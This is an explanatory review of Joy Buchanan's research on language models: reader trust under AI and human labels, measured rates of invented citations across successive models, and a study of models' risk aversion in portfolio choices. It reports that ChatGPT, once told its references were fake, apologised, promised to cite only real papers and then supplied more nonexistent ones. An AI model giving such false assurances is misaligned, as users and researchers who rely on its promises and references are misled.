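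The two results are compatible because a guess about the author is part of a reader's reaction to the text. Someone who spots a suspicious date may decide that the paragraph is wrong and that ChatGPT wrote it, in which case the low trust led to the guess. Readers given a label learn who the author is before they form an impression, so they give better evidence of how knowing the author affects trust. That comparison is still imperfect because the labels were true, so the paragraphs marked as ChatGPT's had different text from those marked as human. If ChatGPT's were more convincing, that could have hidden some prejudice against AI.

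It is less clear why a human label would make people suspicious. Buchanan guessed that simply being told who wrote something made readers wary. Few texts carry a label saying that a human wrote them, so readers may wonder why one was needed.

### The case for labels

In Economist Writing Every Day's *Trusting ChatGPT at JBEE* (2024), Buchanan drew on the extra fact-checks to argue that a possible European Union requirement to disclose AI-generated content would change behaviour, because people read differently when they have to think about authorship at the start. She welcomed the extra caution, since language models were writing more and more of what people read, including scholarly articles.

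The experiment supports the first part of this argument, that labels can change what readers do. It is much weaker evidence that labels make people read more carefully. Buying a fact-check let readers avoid relying on their own reading, and those who saw labels trusted their own judgement less. The fact-check was also immediately available and guaranteed a bonus, whereas a person who sees an AI label on a website usually has to find another source and may just move on.

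The proposed disclosure rule would also differ from the experiment by labelling only AI writing. In the experiment, labels on human writing helped to raise suspicion. Under the rule, readers might assume that unlabelled text is safe and be less careful with human errors and undisclosed AI text.

Later studies show that people do respond to the named source, though not always as Buchanan and Hickman found. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* describes a study in which readers rated the credibility of health advice from 1 to 5. Advice credited to a human nurse averaged 3.53, against 3.13 for an AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Buchanan and Hickman's readers made no such distinction when they saw labels. The subject may matter, since a nurse has training that an anonymous writer may lack. A credibility rating is also easier to give than a decision that costs money. Whether the advice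 matched common sense made about as much difference as who gave it. Medically accurate but surprising advice scored 3.12, compared with 3.46 for advice that people expected. Readers were marking down correct information because it was unfamiliar, which is a bad sign for careful reading.

People who decide to check may also choose a poor method. Fu and Hanaki (2025), in *Paying AI to Detect AI*, asked participants to estimate how much of a fake news article AI had written, and let them pay for help. Participants offered more for an AI detector than for working with other people, although the detector was no more useful. On articles from GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models used, humans did better than the detector. Unlike the detector, Buchanan and Hickman's fact-check never failed.

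Labels probably work best when they come with information readers can use. Liao, a researcher quoted by Penn State, made a similar point about automated fact-checking, saying that people can adjust their trust better when a system explains how it reached a verdict. A label that names the author doesn't show which sentence might be wrong. Buchanan's inference is plausible as a claim about suspicion, but researchers still need to test whether readers who see labels find more errors without wrongly rejecting more true statements.

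Buchanan expected the results to become outdated. She called the study a product of 2023 and said she would like to see it repeated in 2033. A prospective co-author worried that papers on language models would be obsolete before anyone read them. Buchanan thought researchers should write them anyway, because they would serve as benchmarks if the technology advanced quickly.

### Reading, coding and work

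In the same 2024 post, Buchanan wrote that the world's problem is "a lack of good readers", not a shortage of good writers. A version of this view was behind the advice she gave parents in 2021, before ChatGPT, about fantasy stories and coding games. She thought that by the age of 20, a child would need to think of creative ways to apply a new technology as well as understand it from a textbook.

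Economist Writing Every Day described a survey of American manufacturers by Andrew Weaver and Paul Osterman in which firms that needed advanced computer skills were no more likely than others to have long-term vacancies. Firms seemed to have more trouble finding workers who could read well enough, and half wanted production workers who could read something like a ten-page technical article. The survey supports Buchanan's view that reading is valuable, but it didn't compare people assigned fantasy novels as children with people assigned coding games, so it can't show that one prepares people better than the other.

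She repeated the advice in an April 2023 lecture in Indiana, which included a section called "Should You Learn to Code?" She suggested that language models would take over the tedious parts of programming and make it more fun. If so, her experiment implies that more people would be willing to program for less money, though employers might need fewer programmers by then.

In 2024 Buchanan started paying $20 a month for Claude, Anthropic's language model, after it helped her revise a paper. Claude wrote the code for her graphs in R, the programming language her student participants had trained in. She wrote "Maybe I've been 2x-ed" in a post about whether Claude had made her ten times as productive.

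On the blog Economist Writing Every Day, Buchanan predicted that a programmer's skills might come to resemble those of a manager of people, because language models learned from human writing. Engineers in 2026 who spend their days checking an AI's code fit that description fairly well.

In 2024, Buchanan was not worried about mass unemployment "yet", because so many problems remained to be solved. SIEPR's assessment of total employment is consistent with her view so far. The new graduates who may be having a harder time resemble the people she studied in 2019, who were then deciding what to train for.

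A 1958 US government report on office automation, which Buchanan discussed in her lecture, illustrates how hard such predictions are. It correctly predicted that demand for programmers would keep growing. But it also predicted more jobs for secretaries, because their work involved contact with people, and it did not predict the personal computer. At the time, employers usually trained their own programmers. Since then, much of the cost and risk of training has moved to workers, who lose more if their skills go out of date.

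By 2025 Buchanan was predicting, in Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error*, that people would increasingly blame AI mistakes on the user for choosing a weak model, writing a poor prompt or giving the model an unsuitable task. Experienced users had responded to her research in roughly that way. The prediction makes sense for professionals who choose their own tools, but the readers in her trust experiment had chosen neither the model nor the prompt, and had only the paragraph and, in some cases, a label to go on.

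## Tests of language models: false citations and attitudes to risk

### Papers that nobody wrote

Before the trust experiment, Buchanan and Hickman had kept getting false citations from ChatGPT. In a January 2023 post on Economist Writing Every Day, *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist*, they described asking it to summarise research in their field. When they asked how experimenters measure attitudes to risk, it gave a decent-sounding answer with a muddled list of references. One reference was apparently to a classic paper by Vernon Smith on competitive markets, but it had a word of the title changed and the wrong author. The real paper has nothing to do with measuring risk attitudes.

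ChatGPT did worse on a question about perishable assets and price bubbles, citing two papers that did not exist. When Buchanan and Hickman pointed this out, its reply contained an apology, a promise to use only real papers, and two more nonexistent citations. But when they asked about behavioural economics in general, it correctly cited Kahneman and Tversky's "Prospect Theory" and Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*.

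The contrast makes sense because a language model samples from learned probabilities instead of looking up facts. Many texts cite "Prospect Theory" in nearly the same words, so the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) form the real reference. On an obscure topic, the most likely tokens may combine a familiar name, a sensible title and a respectable journal into a citation of a paper that does not exist. Buchanan later wrote on Economist Writing Every Day that language models show users "what literature ought to exist as opposed to what does exist".

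### From a blog post to a count

The post became one of the blog's most-read of 2023, and Buchanan set out to measure the problem with her Samford colleague Olga Shapoval. They wrote three prompts for each category in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification system, which covers all of economics. Economist Writing Every Day's *New Paper with Evidence that ChatGPT Hallucinates Nonexistent Citations* gives examples. The first prompt asked for a short summary of work in the category, with citations. The second asked about a well-known topic, such as technological change in developing countries. The third asked a narrower question, such as how the car industry was changing as the supply of electric vehicles grew. Buchanan and Shapoval then checked whether each cited work existed.

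Buchanan and Shapoval found that more than 30% of the citations from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, did not exist. The Wall Street Journal covered the research in the summer of 2023, according to Samford University. Stephen Hill, also at Samford, joined them for the published version, *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations* (Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval, 2024), for which they put the same prompts to GPT-4, then the paid version. The share of nonexistent citations fell only to somewhat over 20%. On the narrowest prompts, just 57% of GPT-4's citations were real.

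Covering every category was a good choice because it ruled out picking only those where ChatGPT did badly. The evidence that narrow questions cause more false citations is less convincing, because the prompts also differed in other ways. The one about electric vehicles used "explain" instead of "summarize", requested a list with author, year and journal, and concerned recent events. Recency probably matters by itself. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, compared requests for recent references with requests for foundational ones. All ten models tested invented a larger share of the recent ones, by 19 percentage points overall.

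### A forecast that the problem would go away

In June 2023 Buchanan thought it "very possible" that AI companies would soon fix the problem of false citations. By the end of the year she was more confident, and in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* she predicted a quick solution because the errors were so blatant and easy to catch. She did not expect hallucinations (confident falsehoods from a language model) to disappear in general, and she thought AI doctors would make mistakes that no human doctor would.

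In April 2025 she and her co-authors tested GPT-4o with web search on prompts based on the same categories. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*, at least a third of the references were not real. The model also drew on Investopedia, a financial education website, when the prompt had asked for published papers. So well over a year after the forecast, the newer model was doing no better than GPT-3.5 had, even with internet access. A critic on X objected that GPT-4o was too weak to be worth testing.

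That complaint was reasonable, since the study tested only one model, but newer models still invented citations. Naser checked tens of thousands of citations from ten models without web search. GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its citations, down from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%, more than the older Haiku 3.5. These figures are slightly too high, because a second check of 75 supposedly invented citations found that eight were real.

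Topaz, Zhang and colleagues found even higher rates in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (September 2026). They removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it, again without web search. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their responses. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of all 26 models, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer about half the time. About a fifth of the references it did give were invented.

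This test was hard because in 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that Topaz and colleagues had found in print, so there may have been no obvious real paper to supply. A researcher who asks for a few good papers on a topic leaves the model freer to choose famous ones. Most people who look for references with a 2026 model also have web search turned on.

Language models often get citation details wrong even when they can search the web. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of real papers and asked for full bibliographic entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. These errors are milder than inventing a paper, since a reader can usually still find the work.

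The most recent evidence is also the most favourable to Buchanan's forecast. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* ("AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more", 2026), a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study of 50 well-known quirks of language models. The researchers gave the original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the quirks had practically vanished from the newer models, and the newest ones almost never invented references. These findings are compatible with those of Topaz and colleagues, whose newest model dated from May 2026 and whose task was harder.

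Buchanan was therefore probably right that the models would improve, but wrong about how quickly. About three years later, the best models seem to have reached the point she predicted, but weaker models have not yet reached it.

She reasoned that errors this easy to catch would not last. They are indeed easy to catch. In a test described in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, GPT-5 with search tools caught every nonexistent legal citation. But many authors don't check. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in scientific papers and measured how much the share that matched no known work had risen since before ChatGPT. From data up to August 2025, they estimated that 146,932 nonexistent citations would enter four collections of papers that year. The steepest rise began in mid-2024,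 after Buchanan's forecast. The rate was highest, at 1.91% of references, on SSRN, the repository where she had posted her working paper on the problem. Zhao and colleagues also found that 85.3% of such references in biology preprints remained when journals published the papers.

### Reading a preference from one token

In July 2026 Buchanan turned from testing whether models' citations were real to asking them questions without a right answer. For *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), she and Joshua Foster, an economist at Western University in Canada, asked twelve language models to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of how far returns tend to stray from the average. The model had to answer with a single token, A or B.

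The practical motive for testing models' attitudes to risk is that someone who lets an AI agent manage money cannot specify in advance how much risk to take in every situation, so the model's own tendencies determine the rest. Buchanan wrote on the blog that before asking whether people can impose their preferences on such agents, one should ask whether the agents have consistent preferences at all.

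The method rests on a piece of mathematics that economists and AI developers arrived at separately. Before a language model emits a token, it gives every possible token a logit. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With *u* for the logits and the model's randomness setting, or temperature, at 1, the odds of A against B are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(*u*_A − *u*_B).

A and B are equally likely if their logits are equal, and A is about 2.7 times as likely as B if its logit is higher by 1. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden used the same formula for human choices. In his model, each option has a fixed utility, meaning its value to the person choosing, plus a random shock. If the shocks follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities take exactly the softmax form, with utilities in place of logits.

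Economists who study people can't observe utilities directly and have to infer them from choices. For the seven models whose weights are public, Buchanan and Foster could read the logits. Access to logits is more limited for the other five models (two from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google), so they estimated those models' utilities mainly from repeated answers to the same questions.

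The equivalence is exact, but it does not show that a model has preferences in any interesting sense, because it holds for every softmax, including one applied to random scores. Testing for preferences requires checking whether the same utilities explain choices across many different menus.

### The formula for risk

Buchanan and Foster assumed that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

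where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. The number β measures risk aversion. At zero, only the return counts, and the higher β is, the more a portfolio loses for being risky.

One example is a choice between a portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% deviation, and another with a 10% return and a 30% deviation. The table uses the lowest and highest values of β that the study found.

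| Portfolio | R | V at β = 0.0031 | V at β = 0.0114 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% return, 10% deviation | 125 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 10% return, 30% deviation | 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.4 |

The riskier portfolio scores higher at the low value of β and the safer one at the high value. They score equally at β = 5/875, or about 0.0057, where the extra 5 points of return exactly offset the extra 875 of R. By the paper's estimates, eight of the twelve models have a β below this and would lean towards the riskier portfolio, while GPT-4o and three others would lean towards the safer one.

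To estimate β, Buchanan and Foster measured how the gap between the two logits changed with the difference in return and with the difference in R. The effect of return is κ, a scale factor for how strongly utility moves the logits. The effect of R is −κβ, so dividing it by −κ gives β.

All twelve models were risk averse, and β varied nearly fourfold, from 0.0031 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Mistral's Ministral 3. Based on β and the scale factor together, Qwen would pick the riskier portfolio in the example only about 67% of the time, and Ministral would pick the safer one about 62% of the time, so both leanings are fairly mild.

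The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open models' logit gaps on menus that the researchers had chosen to make estimation precise. On menus drawn at random, it explained 48% to 71%, though the estimates of β barely changed.

### Order, irrelevant options and wording

The models were consistent in some respects. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, every model favoured it. Circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, were rare for most models, although Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.857 out of 1 on that test.

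The models did much worse when something changed that should not have mattered. When offered two identical portfolios, seven of the twelve models gave one label, on average, more than 99% of the probability. The researchers showed each menu twice with the labels swapped and averaged out the effect of position, but someone who asks an AI agent such a question once gets no averaging. The researchers also argued that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same. This is contradicted by their appendix, where position alone decided 14% of the open models' choices that traded return against risk, and 42% when the two portfolios had about equal utility.

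The other failure involved a third portfolio that was worse than both of the first two. Adding it should leave the odds between those two unchanged, but the odds changed for every model. Google's Gemma 4 did worst, with a score equivalent to the odds changing by a factor of about 15.

Buchanan and Foster write that the two failures "covary strongly", and suggest that both come from sensitivity to position. The scores in their own table don't bear this out. The correlation across the twelve models is only about 0.24, and it turns slightly negative without Llama 3.1 (8B), one of Meta's open models. Four models show how loose the connection is (1 is a perfect score):

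| Model | Identical portfolios | Irrelevant third portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Part of the pattern may arise because the scores depend on the absolute change in the logits, so a model whose logits react strongly to everything is likely to score worse. Gemma 4 had the largest scale factor of the twelve models and Llama 3.1 (8B) had the smallest.

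The effect of wording is a bigger problem for the idea of an innate preference. The researchers rephrased the question in two other ways for the open models. Ministral's β, the top of the fourfold range, fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both. For Llama 3.1 (8B), presenting the same numbers in a compact list cut β from 0.0091 to 0.00015, or almost no risk aversion. All the estimates stayed positive, so the finding that these models tend to avoid risk is fairly robust, but their ranking depends on the wording.

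### Training in a chosen attitude

It may be possible to change a model's attitude to risk if a user dislikes it. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B), which means they trained it further to adjust its weights. For each practice menu, they calculated the logit gap that a chosen β would produce and trained the model to move its actual gap towards that value. The training also penalised sensitivity to position and to irrelevant options.

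They set two targets, and the estimates on new menus came close to both. For a target of 0.0001 the estimate was 0.000087, and for 0.0045 it was 0.004560. The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but its standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017, imply intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and about 0.004527 to 0.004593, and both targets fall outside them. The misses hardly matter in practice. In the earlier example, the first miss changes the comparison between the portfolios by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

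Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the position bias. The score on irrelevant options rose from 0.920 to 0.948 for the low target but fell to 0.800 for the high one. The paper doesn't report rephrasing the question for the tuned models, which would be the most useful next test because Llama's original β depended so heavily on wording.

### Models that answer without thinking

The twelve models answered without reasoning first, and all were well behind the frontier by December 2026. People increasingly delegate decisions to agents that work through a problem at length before answering. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge this and say they are studying the default a model brings before it reasons. They also had four small models explain themselves before choosing. Position bias grew in all four, while β fell in two and rose in two. For Llama 3.1 (8B), β dropped from 0.0091 to 0.0050, enough to reverse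 the model's choice in the example above. Four small models are weak evidence about the best ones, but these changes are a reason not to treat a one-token answer as a guide to what a reasoning model will do.

The choices were also hypothetical, because nobody has a clear way to pay a language model.

"Innate" is a strong word for models that companies have already trained to be careful assistants. In conference slides titled *Do LLMs Have a Utility Function?*, which did not yet include results, Buchanan and Foster (2026) planned to ask whether that kind of training changes a model's risk aversion. The finished paper shows that deliberate training can change risk aversion, but it does not establish where the original attitude came from.

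*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve study, found similarly mixed results with different games. In the dictator game, most of the open models offered close to an even split, and their estimated dislike of inequality was stronger than people usually show. But when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves. Instructing a model to play a particular character had less effect. In a job-search task, where models accepted or rejected offers in sequence, their choices were harder to explain with any stable preference.

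Cook and colleagues also read the reasoning that some of their models wrote out, and found that it often identified the games as ones from the economics literature. An even split may therefore partly reproduce what the models' training text says people do in dictator games. The same could be true of the portfolio questions, which closely resemble finance textbook exercises, and the one-token answers include no reasoning to check. Buchanan and Foster could learn more by disguising the problem, for example as a farmer's choice between crops with the same averages and deviations.
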